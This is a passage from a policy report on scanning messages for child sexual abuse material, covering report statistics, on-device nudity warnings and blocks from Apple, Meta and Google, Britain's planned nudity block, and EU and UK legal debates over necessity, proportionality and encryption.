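Hungary's reports fell by 77 per cent in 2023, before Messenger encrypted chats by default, so encryption cannot explain the fall. A single video that spreads widely in one country for a few months could produce swings of this size. Germany's increase in 2024 fits NCMEC's explanation more easily. Most Germans send their messages on WhatsApp, which has encrypted them since 2016, so Messenger's encryption made fewer messages unreadable there.

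Encrypted services still produce some reports. Of the 22,580 reports that Czech authorities received in 2024, 11,857 concerned Instagram, where end-to-end encryption was optional, and 620 concerned WhatsApp. WhatsApp can find abuse material in profile photos and user reports. The Czech figures do not show how many people use each app or whether Instagram found the material in private messages, so they are not enough to measure the size of encryption's effect.

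Together, the figures support NCMEC's claim that encryption substantially reduced reports, but the raw fall of 59 per cent exaggerates the effect. Reports have since risen again in at least one country, Austria, which received 21,830 in 2025, up from 18,276 in 2024, according to an answer published by the Austrian parliament.

Fewer reports need not mean that police catch fewer offenders. Danish police opened 2,474 cases in 2022 and 2,097 in 2024, a fall of 15 per cent. Reports about Denmark fell by 66 per cent over those years by NCMEC's count, but rose by 44 per cent by Denmark's own. Whichever is right, the number of cases hardly followed the number of reports. Opponents of scanning could conclude that most of the lost reports were of little use. Alternatively, Danish police may have had time for only about 2,000 cases a year, in which case encryption may have hidden serious crimes that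 they would otherwise have investigated first.

Reports of grooming rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. This category includes sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. Part of the increase may reflect a change in the law, which has required American companies to report the online enticement of children since May 2024. The rise also shows that companies could find far more grooming than before, even in a year when many private chats became encrypted.

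### When the law lapsed

The EU has twice been without the exception that allowed companies to scan messages. Companies responded to these gaps very differently, so the gaps are not clean natural experiments on what scanning achieves.

During the first gap, from December 2020 to August 2021, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and others continued. According to ECPAT Deutschland (2026), a German child-protection group, reports fell by 58 per cent. This is good evidence that Facebook's scanning had produced a large share of them. We do not know how many children went without help, because nobody has published a comparison of the victims identified before, during and after the gap.

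The interruption is not visible in the yearly totals. The BKA received 78,601 reports in 2021, up from 55,635 in 2020, even though the interruption covered seven months of 2021. Companies were still scanning public posts and stored files, and Facebook resumed scanning messages in the summer.

Before the exception lapsed again on 3 April 2026, the BKA warned of a drastic fall in reports. Daniela Behrens, interior minister of Lower Saxony, predicted that important leads would disappear or decline sharply. In late June Meister reported that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, about half of them relevant under criminal law. The average for 2024 was 562 a day, so the fall was at most 11 per cent.

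The BKA told Meister that the number of reports often fluctuates and that it had not found a concrete link between the decline and the end of the exception. Its president, Münch, sounded more worried in osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*. He spoke of a noticeable decrease and said that police could not make up for the missing leads if the decrease continued. A moderate fall over a few months would be consistent with both statements.

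Meister concludes from the steady flow of reports that an EU law on voluntary scanning is unnecessary. But the reports kept coming because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue scanning, citing other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The 2026 gap therefore shows that the predicted collapse did not happen when the exception ended, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if the scanning stopped. It is up to the courts to decide whether those other grounds permit the scanning.

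## Warnings and blocks on the device that report to no one

When a company scans messages and reports what it finds, some innocent people come to the attention of the police. Apple, Google and Meta also offer software that alerts only the person using the phone. A classifier on the phone checks pictures for nudity, and if it detects any, the software blurs the picture and shows a warning or an offer of help. Neither the company nor the police are notified, so the software can work in an encrypted app without anyone else reading the messages.

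These classifiers check for any nudity, which is much more common than child sexual abuse material, and they don't have to determine whether a picture is illegal. A mistake usually means one extra tap for the user.

### How Apple's Communication Safety works

Communication Safety runs on children's accounts that belong to a family group. Parents originally had to turn it on, but it is now on by default for everyone under 18, according to Apple (2026). Apple's support guide describes what happens when a child receives a picture or chooses one to send.

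1. A classifier on the device checks the picture for nudity. Since the iOS 27 update in 2026, it has also checked for gore and violence.
2. If the classifier flags the picture, the phone blurs it and displays a warning. The child can message a trusted adult, leave the conversation, block the contact or read safety advice.
3. A child who continues gets a second warning with the same kinds of help. After that, a teenager can view or send the picture.
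4. A child under 13 cannot view a flagged picture until a parent enters a passcode, if the family has set one. The parent can use a slider to uncover part of the picture instead of looking at all of it.

Apple does not receive the picture or learn that the phone flagged it. The exception is when the child makes a user report, like those described earlier, by pressing a button for reporting nudity in iMessage and FaceTime. The picture then goes to Apple's reviewers, who may pass the report to the police. Apple already offered this button in some countries before it announced in June 2026 that it would expand its reporting tools worldwide.

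The feature covers Apple's own messaging and calling apps, AirDrop, shared albums, and photos that a child chooses to share in some other apps. Developers can build Apple's detector into their apps, but children get less protection in apps without it. An online safety expert told TechRadar that Apple had made genuine progress but that leaving detection to developers was a huge risk to children.

### The message to parents that Apple dropped

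Apple's first version, announced in August 2021, would have involved parents more. Parents could have chosen to be notified if a child aged 12 or under viewed or sent a sexually explicit picture. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explains that the phone would have warned the child first and notified the parents only if the child went ahead. Teenagers would have received warnings, but their parents would not have been told.

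Critics worried about what a violent parent might do after receiving a notification. Apple replied that the feature affected only explicit pictures, so a child could still ask for help by text, but this did not address that worry. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that parents are more likely than strangers to produce child sexual abuse material, and that a notification could expose a child's sexuality to a hostile family. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told the Center for Public Integrity that the software might also flag pictures that were not explicit.

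Gruber (2021) reported that Apple removed the notifications in November 2021 because of the danger to children with violent or abusive parents. Apple also replaced "sexually explicit" in the warning with "naked". The EFF welcomed this change because people often use "sexually explicit" as a pretext for blocking LGBTQ+ material.

The EFF had also argued that the notifications would break end-to-end encryption, which Apple denied. A third person would have learned something about a private message, although Apple would have learned nothing. This report's third question about surveillance is who learns the result, and by that test the notifications would have reduced privacy even if the encryption worked perfectly.

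Apple brought back some parental involvement in 2024 with the passcode for children under 13. TidBITS (2024) noted that it would lead to a new kind of conversation between parents and children about what is appropriate to send and receive. A child who wants to see a blurred picture must now ask a parent, so the parent learns of it. The child can avoid this by leaving the picture blurred, just as a child could have avoided the 2021 notification by stopping at the warning. For young children with abusive parents, the passcode therefore carries some of the same risk as the notification.

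### Meta's and Google's versions

Instagram's nudity protection blurs nude pictures in private messages and is on by default for teenagers. It reminds people about to send a nude picture that the recipient could take a screenshot, and discourages people from forwarding one they have received. Meta runs the check on the phone so it can work in encrypted chats, and does not see the picture unless someone reports it.

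Google Messages has similar warnings, which are on by default for users under 18 and optional for adults. Parents can control the setting for children whose accounts they supervise, while other teenagers can turn it off. Adults with Apple devices can turn on a comparable feature called Sensitive Content Warning.

Google also uses on-device warnings against fraud. On some Android phones, a model checks text conversations with people who are not in the user's contacts for patterns typical of scams. It can also check phone calls if the user has turned that on. When it detects a likely scam, the phone warns the user, who can block the other person. The conversation stays on the phone unless the user reports it.

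The scam detector is the closest working equivalent to the grooming detector that Levy and Robinson proposed, because both have to follow a conversation as one person gains another's trust. But fraudsters often send many people the same story, while a groomer adapts to a particular child. The scam detector therefore shows that a phone can run this kind of software, but not that it would recognise grooming.

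### What people do after a warning

Meta reported in July 2025 that 99 per cent of people had kept nudity protection on. It also reported that more than 40 per cent of the blurred pictures people received in June had stayed blurred, and that in May people who saw a warning about forwarding a picture had decided not to forward it about 45 per cent of the time. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

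The first figure mostly shows that few people change a default. The second is more informative because unblurring a picture takes only a tap, but some recipients may never have reopened the conversation. The third has no comparison group, and some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. Meta could measure the warning's effect by withholding it from a random group of adults and counting how many more pictures they forwarded.

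Even a warning that has a large effect on a single decision may not protect a child from someone who keeps asking. If a warning stopped children from sending a picture 45 per cent of the time, and each decision were independent, only about 2 per cent of children would refuse five requests in a row. The true share would be higher, because a child who refuses once is more likely to refuse again. But a groomer can coach the child to ignore the warning. The buttons for blocking the contact and messaging a trusted adult may therefore matter more than the blur, because they can end the conversation.

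Researchers have also tested warnings on people looking for sexual material. In an Australian-led randomised trial published in 2022, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues advertised a fake website offering "barely legal" pornography, which is legal but presents its performers as very young. Among people who clicked, those who saw a warning were less likely to try to enter the site than those who saw none. In a second trial, the researchers offered men free pornography in return for uploading sexual images of women, and warnings again reduced the number who tried.

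These trials are better evidence of cause and effect than Meta's figures, because the researchers randomly chose who saw a warning. They show that warnings deter some people on the verge of harmful behaviour. But the researchers measured attempts to enter one website and could not follow people who left to look elsewhere. The results are also weak evidence about committed offenders, who already know that what they are doing is illegal.

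### Holiday photos and medical pictures

Apple's support guide gives no accuracy figures for Communication Safety, either overall or by skin tone or age. Outsiders could use lawful nude pictures of adults to test whether the classifier misses nudity more often for some skin tones, and holiday photos to measure how often it raises false alarms. But researchers cannot legally collect nude pictures of children, so they cannot directly measure how often it detects the pictures that matter most.

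In 2023 the *Guardian* tested image-moderation tools from large companies, including Google and Microsoft, on photos of men and women. The tools tended to rate pictures of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable pictures of men, even when the pictures showed exercise or medical examinations. These results give some reason for concern about Apple's classifier. It may do better, but that can't be known without a similar test.

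The harm from these mistakes depends on whether the phone shows a warning or blocks the picture. Suppose a teenager takes, sends or receives 500 pictures a month, nearly all of them harmless. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the phone would wrongly flag about one picture every two months. At 1 in 100, it would wrongly flag about five a month. The teenager can easily tap past a mistaken warning, but a mistaken block could stop them from showing a rash to a doctor.

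### Refusing to send known abuse images

Under the Internet Watch Foundation's upload prevention scheme, an encrypted app checks each file against a list of confirmed abuse images before encrypting it, and refuses to send a match. The foundation's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents this as a way to limit the spread of these images while protecting privacy.

Blocking on the device could help survivors whose pictures people pass on in disgust or as a sick joke. Most of these people are unlikely to install a modified app just to forward one video. If viral sharing accounts for many copies, blocking it would reduce the number of strangers who see the abuse, even if the police never made an arrest.

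A determined offender could get around the block more easily than Apple's 2021 photo search, because the sender learns from a refusal that the picture is on the list. The sender can then crop or alter the picture and try again until it goes through, without anyone finding out about the failed attempts. Apple prevented this by hiding matches from the user's phone, but it could do so only because its system reported matches instead of blocking them. Putting the picture in a password-protected archive would also get past the block, because the archive has a different fingerprint.

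A visible refusal can also expose secret censorship. If a government secretly added a political cartoon to the list, people who tried to send it would notice that they couldn't, and they could tell each other and make the censorship public. A scanner that reports silently gives them no such clue. Visibility would not protect a document that only one or two people have, and it would not help if the government were willing to censor openly.

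The table applies the five questions to Apple's warnings, a compulsory version of upload prevention, and a British plan for compulsory nudity blocking.

| | Apple's warnings for children | Compulsory upload prevention | British device plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it search everyone? | Children's accounts | Everyone who sends files in the app | Children, and adults who have not proved their age |
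| Does anything leave the device? | Only if the child reports a picture | Nothing, if the list is on the phone | No pictures need to, but an age check may send personal data |
| Who learns the result? | The child, and sometimes a parent | The sender | The user |
| Can users see it and switch it off? | They can see it, and parents can switch it off | They see refusals but cannot switch it off | They see blocks, and can switch it off only by proving they are adults |
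| Can someone secretly change the target? | Through a software update, though users would see new warnings | Through the list or an update, though users would see new refusals | Through an update, though users would see new blocks |

A compulsory block changes the answer to the fourth question. This is a serious loss for people who believe the search itself invades privacy, but it matters little to those who think privacy depends on what others learn.

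If the app also reported matches, the police would get leads, but a false match could cause someone to lose their account or be visited by officers. Human reviewers would have to look at private pictures to prevent that. Users would also be less able to detect a secret change to the list if the app reported matches without blocking them.

### Britain's plan for nude images

In late 2025, British Home Office officials wanted phones to block all nudity on screen until users proved they were adults. MacRumors' *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (2025) reported that the government had considered making this compulsory but had apparently decided against it for the time being.

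On 8 June 2026 the government gave Apple and Google three months to activate software that would detect and block nude images on children's phones and tablets, according to Shabana Mahmood (2026), a Labour MP. If they did not, the government would pass a law with fines and, as a last resort, possibly criminal liability for executives. It wanted the block to cover the camera, search, messaging and other companies' apps.

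Ministers had good reason to focus on the camera. In 2024, 91 per cent of the child sexual abuse reports recorded by the Internet Watch Foundation contained pictures or videos that children had made of themselves, often after an adult had groomed or blackmailed them. A list of known images cannot stop a child from taking a new one, but if the phone blocks it, an abuser has no image to threaten the child with or pass on.

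This kind of blackmail is growing. Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) reports that the foundation's service for removing children's images received 19 sextortion reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025. It then received more in six months than in all of 2025. Some of the increase may be because more children have learned about the service.

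By September both companies had made what the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, called "significant commitments". She told MPs on 8 September that they had made progress on blocking nude pictures on children's devices instead of only blurring them, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Apple had already introduced age checks in its operating system and tighter controls in iMessage and FaceTime. But Nandy said the changes did not match the scale of the crisis, and she promised a law.

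The government's main complaint was that the protections did not cover the whole device, according to Eastern Eye's *Can technology really stop children in Britain from taking, sharing or viewing*. A child might get a warning in iMessage but none when taking a picture or using another app. The government also wants apps to prevent children who use them from seeing or sharing nudity.

The planned law would require phones to make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images in any app. The block would be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check could remove it. Ministers have not published a date for the bill or settled which devices it will cover, and they will reconsider the law if companies build the protections first. In October, 106 MPs urged Apple and Google to build them without waiting for the law, according to NSPCC's *MPs demand action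 from Big Tech* (2026).

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, estimated that police would have recorded 11,400 online child sexual abuse offences since June. Nandy had put offences with an online element at about 9,000 in a whole year, so the two figures must measure different things. Neither figure shows how many offences a nudity block would have prevented, since many of the offences involve pictures that already exist or offenders who use their own phones.

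No classifier can meet the standard set by the word "impossible", and a company that tries to miss fewer nude pictures will block more harmless ones. Apple and Google have raised this problem with ministers. The Next Web's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026) gives the examples of holiday photos and a picture sent to a doctor. A law could reduce the harm by letting a child send a blocked picture to a doctor or nurse, but if the phone could not verify the recipient, groomers would soon learn to ask for pictures through this exception.

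### Whether the scanning would grow

Signal objected to the plan the day the government announced it. According to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026), the company argued that surveillance and censorship powers "never remain narrowly scoped", whatever their creators promise. It also warned that the plan would give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over people's most personal information, and called for more spending on education and social services instead.

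Communication Safety at first warned only about nudity in Messages, for families who turned it on. Apple later extended it to other apps, made it the default for children and added warnings about gore and violence. This supports Signal's prediction that the scope will widen, but Apple announced each step and the warnings still don't report anyone. Adding gore is a much smaller change than sending the results to the police. A law requiring the software would matter more because Apple could no longer withdraw it, as it did with its photo search, if a government misused it.

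The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called client-side scanning "the least evil approach", but added that it creates infrastructure for scanning messages. Both judgments can be true, because a block on the phone exposes less than a scan on a company's server but more than no scan at all.

In TechRadar's *The UK's on-device scanning plan is a threat to enterprise environments*, Matthew Lloyd Davies argues that a government-run scanner with deep access to a phone would give attackers a new target and company security teams a blind spot. This objection may not apply to the law as passed, because the published principles do not mention government-run software and Apple's existing classifier is part of its own operating system. Any added software can still contain flaws, though, and classifiers that open pictures from strangers are an obvious target for attackers.

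### Age checks, teenagers and abusive parents

The British plan relies on an age check as well as an image classifier, and a child who gets past the age check can take or see nude pictures without being blocked. Suppose 5 per cent of children get past the check, and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of nude pictures on the other children's phones. If all the children take such pictures equally often, the phones would block about 90 per cent of the pictures. The real figure would probably be lower, because the children who most want to take or see nude pictures have the most reason to get past the check.

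Children can get around an age check on a phone in ways such as borrowing an older brother's phone or using one that a parent has already verified. When British law required pornography sites to check ages, many people turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country. A VPN would not by itself change an age setting stored on the phone, so a check on the device could be harder to avoid than a check on each website.

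Adults would have to give up some privacy to keep doing something legal. An official document or face scan reveals nothing about the pictures they send, but whoever checks it may learn who they are. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objected to the plan as a form of digital ID. The system could limit the loss of privacy by checking once, deleting the evidence and telling apps only that the user is over 18. Apple's developer tools already do something similar by sharing a child's age range with an app instead of a birthday.

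Teenagers have a claim to privacy too. A 17-year-old may want to photograph a mole in an intimate place and compare it with a picture taken a month later, without telling a parent. Under the British plan, the phone would block the photo. Supporters can reply that a child who is being blackmailed has lost far more privacy than this teenager would, and that the attempt is not reported to anyone. This argument is strong for blocking pictures that a child is about to send, but weaker for blocking pictures that stay on the phone.

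Neither a warning nor a block offers much protection from an abusive parent. Parents can switch off Communication Safety on a child's phone, and a parent who wants to photograph a child can use their own phone. A block on the camera could even harm a child if it stopped them from recording an injury as evidence. For these children, the most useful part of Apple's design may be that it lets them choose a trusted adult to contact, but the phone directs children under 13 to a parent or guardian.

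### People who do not want to be stopped

Warnings work only if the person who sees them heeds them, so they are best suited to a child who is unsure or an adult about to forward something without thinking. Two offenders who have agreed to trade abuse images will ignore a warning. Under the British plan, they would not see one once they had proved they were adults, because the block is designed to protect children from nude images and does not look for abuse material on adults' phones.

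Compulsory upload prevention would block uploads by those two offenders only if they used an ordinary app and sent known images without disguising them. Both would still be free to continue, because nobody would learn that they had tried.

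## How regulators, lawmakers and courts have judged the evidence

In Europe, a government that wants private messages searched must show that the search is necessary and proportionate. EU lawmakers have argued since 2022 about whether scanning for child abuse meets that test. In 2026 they provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of a permanent law, but by early December that agreement was in doubt.

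### Necessary and proportionate

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on privacy only if they have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. They must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a public interest or protect other people's rights.

These conditions involve both of this report's measures, effectiveness and surveillance. A method that finds almost nothing does not genuinely serve its purpose, however little it intrudes. If a less intrusive method works equally well, the more intrusive one is unnecessary. Proportionality then means weighing what the method achieves against the surveillance it requires.

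Suppose that scanning everyone's messages would lead police to 100 abused children a year, and that searching only suspects' messages would lead them to 60. Because the narrower search would be less effective, a court would have to decide, with no formula to settle the question, whether helping 40 more children justifies searching millions of people without suspicion. But the wider search would be unlawful, however many children it helped, if it destroyed the essence of privacy.

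EU lawmakers accept that scanning limits everyone's privacy even when companies do it voluntarily. They say so in the temporary scanning rules of July 2026, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). In the same passage, they warn about general, indiscriminate and permanent monitoring. This warning poses a problem for governments that now want to make the temporary rules permanent.

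### The 2022 proposal and its critics

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed letting authorities order messaging and storage services to search for known and new abuse images and for grooming. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the plan included encrypted messages, which companies would have searched through client-side scanning.

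In their joint opinion of 28 July 2022, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of the plan but warned that the plan might endanger ordinary people more than the criminals it was meant to catch. They considered searches of private messages for new images and grooming disproportionate, because the tools are intrusive and make too many mistakes. They also wanted clearer limits on searches for known images. They warned that client-side scanning could give outsiders large-scale access to unencrypted content on people's devices, and that offenders could avoid it by encrypting files in another app first.

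The opinion is advisory, not binding. It concerned orders that would lead to reports to the authorities, so it did not address a phone that blocks a known image without reporting it. Such a block would avoid the objection about outsiders' access but not the one about evasion.

The Council, which represents national governments, received a similar warning from its own lawyers in 2023. They consider scanning private communications without suspicion unlawful, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). They raised the same objection to a milder compromise in 2026, but saw no problem with companies voluntarily scanning public posts.

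### Podchasov v. Russia

In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on an encryption case brought by Anton Podchasov, a user of the messaging app Telegram. Russia's security service had ordered Telegram in 2017 to help decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening its end-to-end encrypted chats for everyone.

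The judges found that Russia had violated the right to private life. Russian law required services to store everyone's messages and gave the security service access to them without adequate safeguards. They also found the duty to decrypt messages disproportionate, because it risked weakening encryption for all users in order to reach a few.

The Court did not consider client-side scanning. A government could argue that a scanner leaves the encryption intact, since the phone checks a picture before encrypting it. Opponents can reply that the judges objected to the effect on innocent users, and that a scanner in an app affects all of them too. This reply is strong against a scanner that reports to the police, because such a scanner gives outsiders some of the access that encryption is meant to deny them, but weaker against one that only blocks pictures and reports to nobody. The ruling matters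 outside Russia because the European Convention on Human Rights also binds Britain and every EU country.

### How encrypted messages came out of the proposal

The European Parliament decided in November 2023 to exclude encrypted messages from scanning. Five countries chaired the Council without brokering a deal among national governments before Denmark succeeded in November 2025 by dropping both compulsory scanning and the scanning of encrypted messages (Euronews, 2025).

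Negotiators from the three institutions began meeting that December. By late May 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, and Meister concluded that client-side scanning was probably no longer being considered.

According to a June 2026 note from the Council of the EU, the law would still apply to encrypted services but would not oblige them to decrypt messages or give anyone access to them. This would protect companies that refuse to scan, without stopping others from scanning voluntarily. The leaked minutes of a Council working party, *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025), record the Council's lawyers saying that the governments' own draft also did not forbid companies from taking measures within encrypted content. When Dutch officials asked whether companies might come under an obligation in practice, the lawyers replied that the wording could be read either way.

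### The temporary rules lapse and return

Companies needed a temporary exception because the EU extended its rules on confidential communications to messaging apps and webmail in December 2020. The exception was supposed to last until a permanent law replaced it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two years.

Parliament wanted to narrow the exception and require judicial approval, according to a press release carried by the Cyprus News Agency. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports that talks with the Council failed on 16 March 2026. Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern the same day, but the exception expired on 3 April.

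In July the Council sent the rules back to Parliament, which approved them on 9 July after adding an exclusion for encrypted messages. The governments accepted the change on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. The renewed rules run until 3 April 2028.

The exclusion covers communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend it to photos that a phone scans before encrypting them. France objected to this "very broad" wording in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but voted for the rules to avoid delaying them. The Council said that accepting the exclusion did not commit it to the same position on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

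The exclusion leaves encrypted messages under the ordinary privacy rules. It does not ban client-side scanning outright, but a company that wanted to scan these messages would need another legal basis.

For readable messages, the temporary rules require companies to use the least intrusive technology available and to assess its effect on privacy. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. This condition is hard to meet for a grooming detector built on a modern language model, because such a detector relies on context to work well. A person must also confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. An encrypted service could report such cases under that rule only by sending private messages from the phone to a reviewer.

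### Who may be searched, and for what

The table compares the Commission's original proposal with the positions that Parliament and the Council took into the talks. Both positions come from a paper by the Council of the EU (2026).

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can authorities make a company scan? | Yes | Yes | No, each company decides |
| New material | Included | Included | Included |
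| Grooming | Included | Excluded, with a review within three years | Included |
| Whose messages? | Everyone's on the service concerned | Those of people or groups under reasonable suspicion | Everyone's |
| Who approves the search? | A court or an independent authority | A court | Nobody |
| Encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | No duty to decrypt or give access |

The Commission has since joined the Council in wanting to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament's negotiators have become stricter and now insist that scanning cover only known material. Governments disagree about what it should cover. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), at least nine wanted to include known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted only known and new images, and some only known ones.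 France and Hungary refused to drop grooming detection.

Because Parliament's approach searches only suspects, its flags are more reliable, but it misses offenders whom nobody suspects. Meister reports that governments also doubt the approach would add much, since police can already demand a suspect's data from a company.

The Council's approach could find unknown offenders, but it faces the legal objection that the Council's own lawyers raised. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that no law allowing mass surveillance would survive in court. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that searching everyone does not become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. His argument is convincing for users, because they lose the same privacy whether a company chooses to scan or an authority orders it to.

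### What the Commission concluded from incomplete data

The temporary rules required the European Commission to judge whether scanning was proportionate. In its November 2025 report, the Commission found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" but added that there were "no indications" that the rules were disproportionate.

The Commission argued that voluntary scanning could not be judged by a minimum number of rescued children, because abuse harms each child so severely. It called the contribution of scanning significant, citing thousands of children identified and millions of images removed. The evidence in the previous sections is stronger for the removals than for the number of children identified because of scanning.

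Critics quote the first half of the verdict. A representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft cited it as evidence that even the Commission cannot say whether mass scanning is proportionate. The second half supports the case for continuing. The Commission proposed the two-year extension three weeks after publishing the report.

The two statements are compatible, but the second carries little weight, because data too poor to show that scanning is proportionate may also be too poor to show that it is not. For example, the companies did not tell the Commission whether they had used the least intrusive methods or assessed the effects on privacy beforehand, which were two of the conditions for the exception.

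The burden of proof matters here, and the Charter places it on whoever limits a right, which favours the critics. Supporters can answer that lawmakers often have to act before the evidence is complete, and that a temporary law with reporting duties is a sensible way to gather it. This was a good argument in 2021, but it became weaker when the Commission's second report found the same gaps as its first, with companies still not using the standard reporting form and countries still supplying partial figures.

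Police could gather better evidence without any more scanning. They could follow 20,000 randomly chosen reports and record whether each one led them to a child they did not already know about, which would measure what the reports added. At the rates estimated earlier from Austria and Sweden, they could expect to find only about 9 to 29 such children.

### The December 2026 talks

By the end of June, the negotiators had settled nearly everything except detection, according to *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026). Another round of talks on 29 September did not resolve that issue. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises a Council note on that meeting. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had no authority from the other governments to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments might accept safeguards such as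 search plans, later reviews, or limiting searches to parts of a service, but the Council did not want these to prevent or delay voluntary scanning.

Ireland then considered approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups instead of relying on its negotiators, according to the German cable. Ireland denied contacting them.

The debate over encryption also reopened. National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's position for talks planned for 8 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that a leaked Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Companies would not have to introduce it, but any that wanted to, or came under political pressure to do so, would face one less legal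 obstacle.

The proposal might also combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, because Parliament had offered targeted searches as an alternative to mass scanning and would now get both. France's representative, by contrast, described giving up scanning of encrypted messages as a concession that governments had already made to Parliament.

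In an open letter published before the ambassadors met, nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, publicised the letter on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

Child protection organisations pressed for the opposite. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless negotiators reached agreement "without delay". A year earlier, a coalition of children's rights groups had asked the EU to permanently allow companies to keep searching voluntarily for all kinds of child sexual abuse, including grooming.

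The scientists know about error rates and security flaws, and the foundation's analysts see the abuse images that scanning is meant to stop, but neither kind of expertise can establish how much privacy a society should give up to protect a child, or whether searching everyone is proportionate. A deal in December is also less urgent than it was in the spring, because companies can rely on the temporary rules until April 2028 if the talks fail. But the Commission's representative argued in November that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching widely across the EU, which is a reason to want a permanent law of some kind.

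### What British law still allows

Britain's Online Safety Act could lead to scanning in encrypted apps. Campaigners had asked the regulator, Ofcom, to require scanning on phones as well, but on 16 November 2026 Ofcom said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". The government's separate plan to block nude images on children's phones would therefore need a new law.

Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom order companies that run messaging services to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Martin reports that Ofcom did not rule out client-side scanning and left the question to this part of the law. Ofcom might in principle order a messaging company to put a scanner in its app, though it could not order Apple to add one to the iPhone.

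Ofcom cannot yet give such an order. The software must first meet government accuracy standards, which came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has passed. Ofcom must also consider an order necessary and proportionate. Accreditation alone cannot establish this, because a tool's precision also depends on the base rate on the service. An encrypted service could also cite *Podchasov* in court, though it would have to persuade judges that the ruling's reasoning about decryption also applies to scanners.

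The rules Ofcom completed in November are narrower. If the British Parliament approves them, large platforms will have to look for known and new abuse images from February 2027, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules will not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need for a redesign will not be enough to excuse a company.

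Ofcom said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting abuse images, and it dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud. Its confidence extends to tools that detect new abuse images, though their recall is hard to measure. That confidence is easier to accept for public posts, because a reviewer who checks a false alarm sees only what the user chose to publish.
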